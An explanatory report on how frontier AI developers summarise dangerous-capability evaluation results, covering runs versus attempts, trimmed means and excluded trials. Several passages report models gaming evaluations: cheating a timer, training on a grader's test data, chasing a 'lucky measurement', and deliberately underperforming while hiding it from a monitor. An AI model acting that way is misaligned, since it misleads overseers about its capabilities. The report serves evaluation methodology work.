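# Averages, Distributions and Rare Outcomes in Dangerous-Capability Evaluations of Frontier AI Models

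## Runs, attempts and capability thresholds

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. Companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their day) run these tests before release and often during training. Several, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have published safety policies with capability thresholds, which are levels of a dangerous capability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards.

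A model that fails a task on one attempt may solve it on the next, and two models trained in the same way may differ in what they can do. A developer usually has to judge from a small number of results whether a model has reached a capability threshold. That judgment can depend on whether the developer averages the results, looks at their whole distribution, or estimates how often a rare high score would occur. It also depends on whether the results come from repeated attempts by one model or from repeated training runs.

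### What it means to be below a threshold

Developers define their thresholds by what a model could bring about. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, has one for AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and deploy chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Developers cannot test that directly, so they test proxies. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives the example of a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen as a proxy for whether an amateur could build a weapon with the model's help.

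The proxies range from cheap to very expensive. The cheapest design in *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, of its members' practice, compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model its developer has already judged safe. A "bottleneck" assessment focuses on one skill that experts believe a novice would need, but lack, to make a weapon, such as laboratory technique. A "threat simulation" goes further and has novices work through a simulated version of the main steps, some with the model and some without, to measure how much the model raises their success rate.

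Developers then have to decide whether a score means that a model has reached a capability threshold. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), automated tests come with "indicative thresholds", which are scores set in advance to signal that a model may have reached a capability threshold. If a model scores below them, an internal Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it lacks the capability and recommend no further action. The group also weighs other evidence and may ask for deeper tests. (This version dates from April 2025. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting the document in August 2026.) Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds a margin through "alert thresholds", which flag a model that might reach a critical level before its next full assessment. Google considers the risk of further development and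 deployment acceptable if a model reaches none of the critical levels. Anthropic commits to less, writing that it cannot yet say in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

"Below the threshold" is therefore a judgement based partly on scores. In all these procedures, evaluators infer from a low score that a model lacks a capability. A test used for this purpose is a rule-out evaluation.

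### False all-clears and false alarms

A false all-clear is a verdict of "below the threshold" on a model that has the capability. A false alarm is the opposite verdict on a model that lacks it. OpenAI asks for evaluations with "high precision and high recall". Recall is the share of capable models that a test flags, so low recall means false all-clears. Precision is the share of flagged models that have the capability, so low precision means false alarms.

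After a false all-clear, a company may release a dangerous model without the safeguards its own policy calls for, and learn of the mistake only when someone misuses the model. A false alarm leads to expense, delay and restrictions on legitimate users. Where the potential harm is mass death, a false all-clear is surely the worse mistake, but developers cannot ignore false alarms, because a test that flags every model is uninformative. No one has good figures for how often either mistake happens. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), which presents a theoretical model of such testing, notes that it is hard to infer from real evaluations how sensitive they are, meaning how often they would catch a capability that is there.

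An evaluation can give a false all-clear because of bad luck in a small sample or because of weak elicitation. Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools or further training to bring out everything a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes an example from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one class of vulnerability. Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps), and it exploited 71% with one attempt and 100% with several. Statistics on repeated results can account for chance, but they could not have revealed this gap, because every original score came from the weaker set-up. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot put an upper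 bound on capability, though they accept that for misuse it would be enough, in principle, for evaluators to elicit capabilities better than attackers can. OpenAI similarly treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on capability.

An evaluation can fail to rule out a dangerous capability without showing that the model has it. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the company's highest cybersecurity threshold. Although this was weaker than a finding that Astra had the capability, OpenAI paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests is not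 a strong argument that the risk is high either.

### Four places where results vary

A recipe is everything that determines the outcome of training except the random seed: the base model, the data, the procedure, the settings and the software. The seed is a number that controls the random choices in training, which typically include some of the model's starting values and the order of the data. A training run executes the recipe once with one seed and produces one saved model, or checkpoint. Running the same recipe with a new seed produces a somewhat different model.

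An attempt is one try at a task by a fixed checkpoint. Language models normally pick each word partly at random, so the same checkpoint can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

Results also depend on which questions are asked, since a test includes only a sample of the possible questions. *New Report* (February 2026), from the US standards institute NIST, separates a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy across the larger population of similar questions. It also shows that the same average can hide different patterns. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks. On word problems about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question, but the questions differed a good deal in difficulty. On logical fallacies, the models were less consistent on each question, and the questions differed less in difficulty.

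The people who take part in a test are a fourth source of variation. Novices in a threat simulation differ in manual skill, and two experts may grade the same answer differently. Trials with people are also slow. Anthropic supported a large wet-lab trial and still calls the results ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished.

The mean is the sum of the scores divided by their number. The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a single score from the mean (strictly, the square root of the average squared distance). The mean of a sample is itself uncertain, and its standard deviation, called the standard error, shrinks with the square root of the number of independent scores. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method whose ranges would contain the true value 95% of the time over many repetitions. *Measuring all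 the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a model that gets half the questions right on a 164-question coding test. The standard error is 4 percentage points, so the 95% interval is roughly 42% to 58%.

In that example, each imagined repetition tests the same model on a new sample of questions. The interval therefore accounts for chance variation in the questions and in the model's answers, but not for chance differences between training runs.

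### Why ten attempts are not ten runs

Wang splits the variance of a score (the square of its standard deviation) into a part that comes from the questions and a part that comes from the model's varying answers. The same rule, the law of total variance, separates training runs from attempts. Hold the questions fixed. Let $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ be the standard deviation between the true average scores of different training runs, and $\sigma_{\text{att}}$ the standard deviation between attempts by one checkpoint. If a developer carries out $R$ training runs and gives each checkpoint $K$ attempts, the variance of the overall mean is

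$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{att}}^2}{RK}.$$

Increasing the number of attempts, $K$, shrinks only the right-hand term. With a single training run ($R = 1$), the left-hand term stays at its full size however large $K$ is.

In a hypothetical example, scores have a standard deviation of 0.10 between training runs and 0.20 between attempts by the same checkpoint. A developer with ten attempts by one checkpoint would compute a standard error of 0.20/√10, or about 0.06. If the average is used to estimate what the training recipe typically produces, the standard error is about 0.12, because it must also include the variation between runs. A thousand attempts by that checkpoint would reduce it only to about 0.10, while one attempt from each of ten training runs would reduce it to about 0.07.

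Worse, the developer cannot detect the problem from the ten attempts, because estimating the spread between runs requires at least two runs and here there is only one. Treating repeated measurements of one unit as if they were independent units is a mistake statisticians call pseudoreplication, a term that *GYROval* (2026) takes from Hurlbert. The same paper gives a correction from survey sampling, the design effect, $1 + \rho(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of measurements per unit and $\rho$ is the share of the variance that lies between units. In the invented case, $\rho$ is 0.2, so the design effect is 2.8 and ten attempts are equivalent to about three and a half independent draws. However, the correction requires a value for $\rho$, which the developer cannot estimate from one training run.

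*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) reports this problem in real models. The study compared ways to fine-tune a model to reason in Greek (fine-tuning is a short round of further training on a finished model). Three runs of one recipe, differing only in the seed, scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a wider gap than any effect the researchers had been interpreting. The resulting models always chose the most likely next word, so ten attempts by the first would have scored 76.2, or very nearly, every time. A developer who saw only those attempts would have had no sign that another run could score much lower. Three runs are too few to show how often such a low score occurs. The study also used an ordinary accuracy test, whereas the concern in a dangerous-capability test is an unexpectedly high score.

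Attempt noise can also be mistaken for a difference between runs when each checkpoint gets few attempts. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) measured this by sorting problems into difficulty groups based on a model's sampled answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, two sortings by the same checkpoint agreed at 0.798 and sortings by checkpoints from different seeds agreed at 0.751, so most of the disagreement between seeds would have been there without any retraining. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), the spread between attempts and the spread between runs were of similar size. There seems to be no fixed ratio that would let a developer estimate the spread between runs from the spread between attempts.

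### Where repeated training happens

Developers normally carry out the full training of a frontier model only once because of the cost. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, including only about $500 million on the final training runs of the models it released. Doing those final runs ten times would have used the entire $5 billion. Academic studies at far smaller scale also limit repeat runs. *SPICE* (2026) reports one seed per configuration and cites other pretraining studies that do the same. *ReScraper* (2026) trains with five seeds only at its smallest model size, 400 million parameters, and describes this as common practice.

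Fine-tuning is cheap enough to repeat. OpenAI wants its tests to approximate what an attacker could extract from a model, including through fine-tuning if it plans to release the weights (the numbers that make up the model, which let anyone train it further). Testers may also need a variant that does not refuse dangerous questions, which can take more training. Kirouane and Petrocheilos did all their training on one machine with eight processors. A developer can afford to run a training recipe ten times on that hardware, and so can an attacker who has the weights.

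Runs and attempts are easier to confuse in tests of whether a model can automate AI research. All three companies have thresholds for this ability, and a natural task is to have the model train or fine-tune a smaller model, so each attempt contains a training run. Ten attempts give ten training runs of the smaller model, but there is still only one training run of the model under test. Any luck in the smaller model's runs becomes part of the variation between the tested model's attempts.

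Most of the remaining evidence comes from research on small models. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers five model sizes, with ten seeds at each. For *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained twenty one-billion-parameter models, ten with different starting values and ten with different data orders. Applying these results to a frontier model requires assuming that the spread between runs is similar for much larger models and quite different tasks.

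### An example with ten runs

Suppose a developer fine-tunes one base model ten times on the same data with the same settings, changing only the seed, and scores each of the ten checkpoints from 0 to 1 on a test of a dangerous capability. The threshold on this test is 0.60. The example is invented, and for now each score counts as an accurate measure of its checkpoint. In order of size, the scores are:

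0.38, 0.40, 0.41, 0.42, 0.43, 0.44, 0.45, 0.46, 0.48, 0.83

The mean is 0.47, well below the threshold. The median, which is the middle score or, with an even number of scores, the midpoint of the middle two, is 0.435. It is lower than the mean because it does not depend on how high the top score is. The model passes on either figure but fails by a wide margin on the maximum, which is 0.83.

Whether passing the model would be a false all-clear depends on what the developer claims. If it plans to release the checkpoint that scored 0.42, keep its weights secret and delete the other nine, then nobody will use the model that scored 0.83. If it plans to publish the base model's weights, the claim has to cover what other people's fine-tuning runs might produce, and one of the ten runs here scored well over the threshold. A trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme scores before averaging, would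 exclude that run, while a bound on the rate of such runs would depend mostly on it. This all assumes that the developer saw the high score. If it had stopped after three of the ten runs, taken in random order, it would have had a 70% chance of missing the 0.83, in which case the mean, median and maximum would all have been below the threshold.

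## What developers report about repeated runs

In the ten-run example, the model passed when judged by its mean or median score but failed when judged by its maximum. Developers publish their real results in system cards, the long reports that accompany new models, and a single card may use all three summaries and others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is an example. Anthropic announced this model in April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners, mainly because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. For most of its tests in biology and AI research, the company specifies a level of performance that it would consider notable or that matches a certain amount of skilled human work.

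| Test | Results behind it | Summary | Level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a virology protocol | 12 people using the model | Mean number of critical failures | Below 1.8 of 18 | 4.3 |
| Expert red teaming, known weapons | More than a dozen experts | Median grade, from 0 to 4 | 2 or more | 2 |
| Expert red teaming, new weapons | The same experts | Share giving the top grade | A third, and at least three | None |
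| Planning a biological catastrophe | 10 people using the model | Any single success | One plan | None |
| Predicting and designing RNA sequences | 8 attempts | Mean | Above 75% of human participants; above the best of them | First level passed, second missed |
| Speeding up a program for graphics chips | Not stated | Best result | 300-fold (40 hours of work) | 399-fold |
| Speeding up language-model training | Not stated | Average | Over 4-fold (4 to 8 hours) | 52-fold |
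| Training a four-legged robot | Not stated | Best result | Over 12 points (4 hours) | 30.9 |

### Means, medians and single successes

In the virology trial, biologists with PhDs but no weapons background had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those written with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The best of the twelve protocols had two, so none would have worked.

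The mean and the best result agree here, but Anthropic's criterion refers only to the mean. Suppose that eleven people had made five critical failures each and the twelfth had made none. The mean would have been 4.6, further from the notable level than the real result, even though one person had a protocol without a fatal error. (Anthropic stresses that even a perfect protocol is hard to carry out in a laboratory.)

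In the red-teaming exercise, experts graded how much the model would help someone build a weapon, from 0 for nothing beyond textbooks to 4 for insights that few experts could supply. For known weapons, Anthropic looks at the median grade. For new and worse weapons, it looks for a 4 from at least a third of the experts. Two biology experts gave a 3 and nobody gave a 4. Requiring a third of the experts prevents one over-impressed grader from deciding the result. That risk is real, since one expert warned that the model may appear most helpful where users know least, partly because they miss its errors there. But the rule also means that four grades of 4 on a panel of fifteen would fall short of the threshold.

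In the catastrophe-planning trial, ten biologists each wrote a plan with the model's help. Anthropic would have treated even one plan as notable if the graders found it both substantially improved by the model and credible to execute, and if the results stood out from those of earlier models. No plan qualified. This is the most cautious of the biology criteria, but the sample is small. If one in ten such biologists could write a plan of that kind, a trial of ten would still contain no success about 35% of the time.

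Anthropic's human comparison for the RNA task came from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company that had given the same problem to 57 specialists. For the higher of the two levels, Anthropic compares the model's average over eight attempts with the best specialist's result. This comparison is uneven, because a model could beat the best specialist on two of its eight attempts and still miss the level. Anthropic notes that some attempts by Mythos Preview came much closer to the best human prediction score than earlier models had. It also plots individual attempts, which shows the spread as well as the mean.

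For other automated biology tests, Anthropic reports the highest score across several snapshots, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training, and a "helpful-only" version without the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. On two long virology tasks, where anything above 0.80 is notable, the results were 0.81 and 0.94. Taking the highest of several noisy scores pushes the figure up. If five snapshots were equally able and each score had a standard deviation of 0.03, the highest would be about 0.035 too high on average. This errs on the safe side when the aim is to rule out a dangerous capability, but it makes small differences between models hard to interpret, such as 0.81 versus 0.79 for Opus 4.6. And because the snapshots come from a single training run, their maximum does not cover what a new run of the same recipe might produce.

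The best score in the chip-programming test depended at least as much on elicitation as on the model. Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with the standard scaffold and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. The 427-fold speedup was higher than the 399-fold speedup achieved by its more capable successor.

### Excluded runs

Anthropic checks every transcript from its AI research tests for technical faults, refusals and cheating. Mythos Preview cheated in two ways that the company had not seen in these tests before. In a task to speed up language-model training, it moved the computation into a function outside the timed part of the program. In a forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained on it. Anthropic excluded all trials with any of these problems from the final scores and checked the top-scoring trials by hand.

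Excluding a cheated trial is justified because a program that gets around the timer is no faster, so its score is not evidence that the model can speed up AI research. Exclusion matters most when the summary is the best score, because a single cheated trial could otherwise set it.

Anthropic does not publish how many trials it excluded, and the number affects what the remaining scores mean. A model that often cheats has fewer honest trials left to count, and the best score from eight trials tends to be lower than the best from twenty. The excluded trials may also be the harder ones, and nobody knows what the model would have scored in them without the shortcut. A reader can probably ignore the exclusion of two trials out of twenty, but if twelve were excluded, the evaluators ought to close the loophole and run the test again.

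The hand checks have a similar gap. Checking the top scores catches results that are too high, which suits a public leaderboard, but in a rule-out evaluation a score that is too low is the worse error. Anthropic found such an error during the same evaluations. A bug had limited models to 200,000 tokens of context (roughly, the amount of text a model can take in at once) even where they could handle a million. The company reran the tests for Opus 4.6 and corrected its scores. Reading a random sample of low-scoring transcripts would be a sensible addition.

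One of Anthropic's omissions is harmless. Its plot of the RNA results leaves out attempts that scored below the median human, but Anthropic states in the caption that there was one such attempt, by an older model. Leaving out a low score conceals little in a test where the concern is high scores.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that gives a model five hours to improve a small open model and scores any trial in which it cheats as zero. Suppose a model cheats in four of ten trials and averages 0.60 in the other six. Its average score is 0.60 if the four trials are excluded and 0.36 if they count as zero. In a rule-out evaluation, scoring cheating as zero makes a model look less dangerous the more often it cheats, though a zero may be a fair penalty in a competition.

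Refusals raise the same problem, because the way they are scored can determine whether a model exceeds a threshold. OpenAI tests practical laboratory knowledge with 60 multiple-choice questions and an indicative threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63% if refusals and evasive answers count as failures and 90% if they count as successes. OpenAI describes the higher figure as a conservative upper bound. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its calculations. On OpenAI's test that method would give about 86%, so two of the three methods put Astra above the threshold. Testing a helpful-only version avoids most of this problem, and OpenAI does so for its highest biological threshold.

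It is not always obvious what should count as a cheat. In ExploitGym, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI gives credit only if the model used the intended flaw. That makes sense for measuring a particular skill, but a real attacker could use any flaw that works. In a related test, ExploitBench, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then took control of the program using a different published flaw it recalled. OpenAI kept the result, which seems right for a test of whether a model can break into software, but warned that familiarity with old flaws may have inflated the scores.

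### Lucky measurements

The best of many results can also mislead when the variation comes from the measurement. Anthropic describes a session in which a user asked Mythos Preview to make some code run faster. After optimising the code, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, and in its notes it described the aim as a "lucky measurement". It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best after noting a stable median of about 7.58.

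The supposed record did not reflect any improvement in the code. It was about two standard deviations better than a typical measurement. If measurements are independent and normally distributed, 160 of them will include at least one that good about 97% of the time.

The best result is a reasonable summary of what a model can do only if each score is accurate. One break-in across 160 attempts shows that a model can break into the system, but a single fast timing may be noise. It is often easy to check a score by measuring the winning solution again. The record in this session was only 1.4% better than the median, and noise of that size could not explain how the 399-fold speedup in Anthropic's test exceeded the 40-hour level of 300-fold.

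### How OpenAI and Google count attempts

OpenAI's cybersecurity tests often give several chances. On SRE-Bench, which asks models to work out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI reports both pass@1 and pass@4. Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges at pass@4, against 68.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. ExploitBench is more generous still. It pools five attempts and gives credit for every distinct step towards an attack that appears in any of them, so the pooled score can be higher than the best single attempt. (OpenAI refers to these attempts as seeds, but they are attempts by one trained model and involve no retraining.)

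Results from Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, show how much the choice of measure matters. On a set of ten long attack scenarios, Astra solved nine at least once, while its average success rate was 59%. GPT-5.6 Sol solved six at least once and averaged 27%. The number of scenarios solved at least once is more informative about a patient attacker who can keep trying, while the average is more informative about an attacker who gets one chance.

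OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test measures whether an attacker can talk the model into giving harmful help, and the model succeeds only if it withstands all n attacks. This is much harsher than an average. A model that withstands each independent attack 99% of the time would withstand 100 in a row only 37% of the time. For prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, OpenAI instead averages over individual queries and reports a 99.79% success rate for the model. At that rate, a system handling a thousand independent attacks would fail about twice on average.

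Few of these headline figures come with a statement of uncertainty. In several system cards from early 2025, OpenAI gave 95% intervals based on the bootstrap, a method that draws repeatedly from the existing results to see how much a summary varies. The company resampled only the attempts and kept the questions fixed. It warned that the intervals could be too narrow for small datasets, especially where a success rate was near 0% or 100% and attempts were few. This warning is important for rule-out evaluations because if a model fails a task on all four attempts, every bootstrap sample will also contain four failures, and the interval will show no uncertainty about that task.

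In the Astra card, OpenAI gives confidence intervals for some tests, including its fixed set of jailbreak prompts and its tests of deliberate underperformance. In one underperformance test, the model answers each of 400 questions three times. Treating these answers as 1,200 independent results, an error called pseudoreplication, would make the interval too narrow.

Google publishes separate reports under its safety framework. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation, and includes a more exploratory section on misalignment. Google's system has two levels, so a model can fall between them. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a page on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company documents.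 That is more informative than a plain "below", but a reader would still need the number of attempts and the rule for combining them to know how close the model came.

### What reporting standards ask for

STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025 for chemical and biological tests, calls for developers to give a representative result, such as a mean or a maximum, along with its uncertainty and the number of runs. Developers should also state which version of the model they tested and what results would have ruled a capability in or out.

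Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview gives much of the information needed to interpret its results, including the number of people in each group of the virology trial, the number of attempts at the RNA task and the level that would count as notable. The table of AI research results is less informative. It lists best scores and averages without the number of trials or an interval for any of them. A best score is almost impossible to interpret without the number of trials, because it tends to rise with every extra attempt.

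The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for scientifically rigorous and reproducible evaluations but lets developers choose how to summarize the results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July, describes a company compliance framework that covers both the EU code and California's law on frontier AI. NIST's February 2026 report is more exact about statistics. It distinguishes between a benchmark's own questions and the wider population of questions, which developers could use to determine which uncertainty their interval needs to cover.

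The largest gap would remain even under this guidance, because a developer could report attempts, intervals and exclusions in full and still have tested a model from only one training run. Reporting the number of training runs on a separate line would at least stop readers from confusing repeated attempts with repeated training runs.

### Tests that no longer rule anything out

A rule-out evaluation is useful only while models fail it. Anthropic writes that Mythos Preview, like the models just before it, beat the top human performance levels on the company's automated AI research tasks, so these tasks no longer provide evidence that a model is below the threshold. Anthropic still publishes some of the scores to compare models but does not use them in its decision. The choice between a best score and an average no longer matters for these tests, because the model passes the relevant levels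 by a wide margin either way.

OpenAI has the same difficulty. It has retired its older capture-the-flag tests (contests in which a player breaks into a prepared system) and may retire two of the four tests it uses for the lower of its two biology thresholds. One of the replacements uses only software flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and several biology tests use unpublished laboratory results. Both choices make a model less likely to score well from memory.

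Because the automated tasks were saturated, Anthropic relied on other evidence that Mythos Preview could not take over AI research. The main reason it gives is a judgement by the executive responsible for its safety policy, based on how employees were using the model and where it failed. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four more thought it had an even chance of doing so after three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall after follow-up conversations, as they had with the previous model, but it held none this time. It did investigate early claims that the model had made major research contributions, and found that the contributions were smaller than people had first thought, or different. Anthropic acknowledged that following up only positive claims, which would have raised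 its estimate of the model's abilities, introduces a bias. Hand-checking has the same problem.

Anthropic also combined hundreds of benchmarks into one capability index and compared the index's recent rate of improvement with the earlier rate. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the recent period began, so the choice of starting point determines whether the measured pace at least doubled. Anthropic's threshold concerns AI itself doubling the pace of AI progress. The company argued that human research had caused the gains and concluded that the model was below the threshold, but wrote that it was less confident in this conclusion than for any prior model.

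The error bars on that index come from recalculating it 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. They show how much the index depends on the choice of benchmarks, but not how much it depends on the training run.

### Which thresholds models have crossed

OpenAI had rated earlier models High in cybersecurity, the lower of its two levels. A few weeks after its August announcement about Astra, the company confirmed that the model had reached Critical, the higher level. The most direct evidence came from a few long attempts against real products. Working without expert guidance and with up to 64 helper agents, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and built a working attack in 29 hours. The browser version it attacked lacked some protections, so OpenAI had Astra adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The model also broke through an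 operating system's defences within 12 hours.

Irregular's tests were less alarming. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, but none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Even one working attack is strong evidence that a model has crossed the highest threshold, whereas an average over those challenges would have been weak evidence. However, OpenAI's definition refers to "many" hardened systems, so a single success is not enough to meet it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both models OpenAI launched in November, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, are also at Critical.

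Developers now mostly assume that their models have the capability relevant to known biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI treats Astra as High, and EconoTimes reports the same level for both GPT-6.2 models. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having the equivalent capability but noted that it is hard to be sure. In its executive summary for Mythos 5.1, a later model, Anthropic judges outright that the model has this capability.

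The claim that remains is about new and more dangerous weapons. Anthropic holds "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 falls short of this level. OpenAI bases its own all-clear for Astra on four tests of biological prediction, all of which the model failed:

| Test | Astra's best reported score | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging of virus shells used in gene therapy | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Effects of mutations on a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
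| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Evolution of a virus and its bacterial host (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary. For three of the tests, it used the better of two results, one from the ordinary model and one from a helpful-only version. The helpful-only version did slightly better on two of these tests and slightly worse on the protein test, where it scored 0.35 against the ordinary model's 0.40. That difference is small compared with the distance to the threshold. The virus-shell result is much closer to its threshold, so an interval would help there.

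Repeating these tests would not reveal a model that was underperforming on purpose, because the averages in the table would look equally steady. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read Astra's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra deliberately failed. This tested whether Astra could hide underperformance when told to, and it is not evidence that Astra held back in the biology tests.

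Anthropic has also changed its threshold for new weapons. In April the threshold referred to "significantly" helping well-supported groups, and Anthropic conceded that on a very literal reading Mythos Preview and many other models had already crossed it. By July a model had to be able to stand in for the scarce experts a weapons project would otherwise need. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists this change and a change to the threshold for automating AI research. The new wording may well be closer to the danger Anthropic had in mind, but "below the threshold" no longer meant the same thing in July as it had in April.

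Developers' assurances that their models lack dangerous capabilities have weakened fastest for AI research. In September, OpenAI placed Astra below High for self-improvement, partly because it scored 78% on a test built from 41 real bugs in the company's research experiments. If those bugs are a sample of the ones researchers meet, the 95% interval runs from about 65% to 91%, a wide range on which to base a verdict. EconoTimes reports that less than eleven weeks later, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra at High, with GPT-6.2 Sol still below. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations used for this threshold from those included only for information, which makes it easier to see which results a verdict depends on.

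Anthropic concluded in July that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its AI research threshold. METR (2026), an independent tester of frontier models, examined Anthropic's newer flagship, Claude Mythos 5.2, before its release in November. METR found it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, based mainly on one task about training a small language model quickly and on information from Anthropic. METR thought full automation of AI research was unlikely, but said it was uncertain. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2, which is available to everyone, is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, so METR's capability findings apply to it too.

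## The case for central and trimmed summaries

Many of the levels in these system cards apply to a mean or a median, with good reason. A developer with ten results wants a figure that would change little if it ran the test again. If scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of ten varies almost twice as much from one repetition to the next as the mean of ten does. The highest score also rises with the number of runs, from about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, on average, with ten runs to about 2.5 with a hundred. Two developers with equally capable models could therefore publish different maxima simply because one did more runs. On this view, an extreme score in a small sample is mostly noise, and a fair comparison needs a stable estimate of the centre.

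### The interquartile mean

Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, have long had this problem. They compare algorithms by training each one a few times on a set of video games, but an algorithm can do well in one run and badly in the next. More runs would help, but even five runs on each of the fifty-odd games in the standard Atari set take more than 1,000 days of computing on one graphics processor. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) examined how far anyone can trust results from so few runs.

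They trained several published algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, for a total of 18,200 runs, including some extra runs for checking. Then they drew small samples from these to see what a laboratory with only three, five or ten runs would have reported. On their scale, 0 is the score of a program that plays at random and 1 is that of an average human.

Papers on this benchmark commonly reported the median across games. Agarwal and colleagues found that this median was still quite uncertain with 50 runs. In one experiment, they compared an algorithm called SPR with a copy whose scores they had raised by a fixed percentage. Using medians, they needed 25 runs to detect a 25% improvement and 100 runs to detect a 10% one. The median was also biased, since its expected value depended on the number of runs. For SPR, it shifted by 0.05 between 3 and 100 runs, while SPR's advantage over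 a rival was about 0.08.

The plain mean has a different weakness because one extreme score can change it substantially. Two algorithms scored more than 50 times the human level on one game. That game alone adds about 0.9 to each algorithm's average over 55 games, which is nearly the full difference between random and human play.

Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend the interquartile mean (IQM), which drops the lowest quarter and the highest quarter of all the scores and averages the rest. If $Q(u)$ is the score below which a share $u$ of the results lies, then

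$$\text{IQM} = \frac{1}{0.5}\int_{0.25}^{0.75} Q(u)\,du.$$

This version of the formula comes from *KernelGenBench* (2026), a test of how well language models write fast programs for graphics chips. It also works when the number of scores is not divisible by four, because it gives partial weight to scores on the boundary. For SPR, the IQM shifted by only 0.006 between 3 runs and 100, and its confidence intervals were much narrower than the median's. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a book-length introduction, still recommends the IQM.

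The IQM is a compromise between the mean and the median. When scores follow a normal distribution, the mean is the most precise of the three. In large samples, the IQM needs about 20% more runs to match the mean's precision, and the median about 57% more. If one score in ten instead comes from a distribution with the same centre but three times the spread, the mean and the median become about equally precise, and the IQM needs over a fifth fewer runs than either. Trimming works well here because the extreme scores are as likely to be low as high, so they provide little information about the centre.

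To put an interval around the IQM, Agarwal and colleagues use a stratified bootstrap, which resamples the runs separately for each game. The middle 95% of the recalculated IQMs form the interval. When they checked this method against 200 runs of one algorithm, the intervals were about right with ten runs per game but too narrow with three. Ten runs are enough because 26 games together supply 260 scores. For the mean score on a single game, bootstrap intervals needed at least 20 to 30 runs, and for many games even 30 were too few. (They also recommend plotting the share of runs above each possible score.)

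Agarwal and colleagues also argue against reporting the best result. An algorithm called CURL had appeared to beat an older one, DER, but CURL's published score was the highest of ten evaluations during training. When they scored DER the same way, it came out far above CURL. If a user would train an algorithm N times and keep the best model, they say, the evaluation should cover that whole procedure, and N runs provide only one observation of it. An attacker who fine-tunes a model ten times and keeps the most dangerous version is following such a procedure, so a developer's ten runs show its outcome only once.

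### Error bars on an average score

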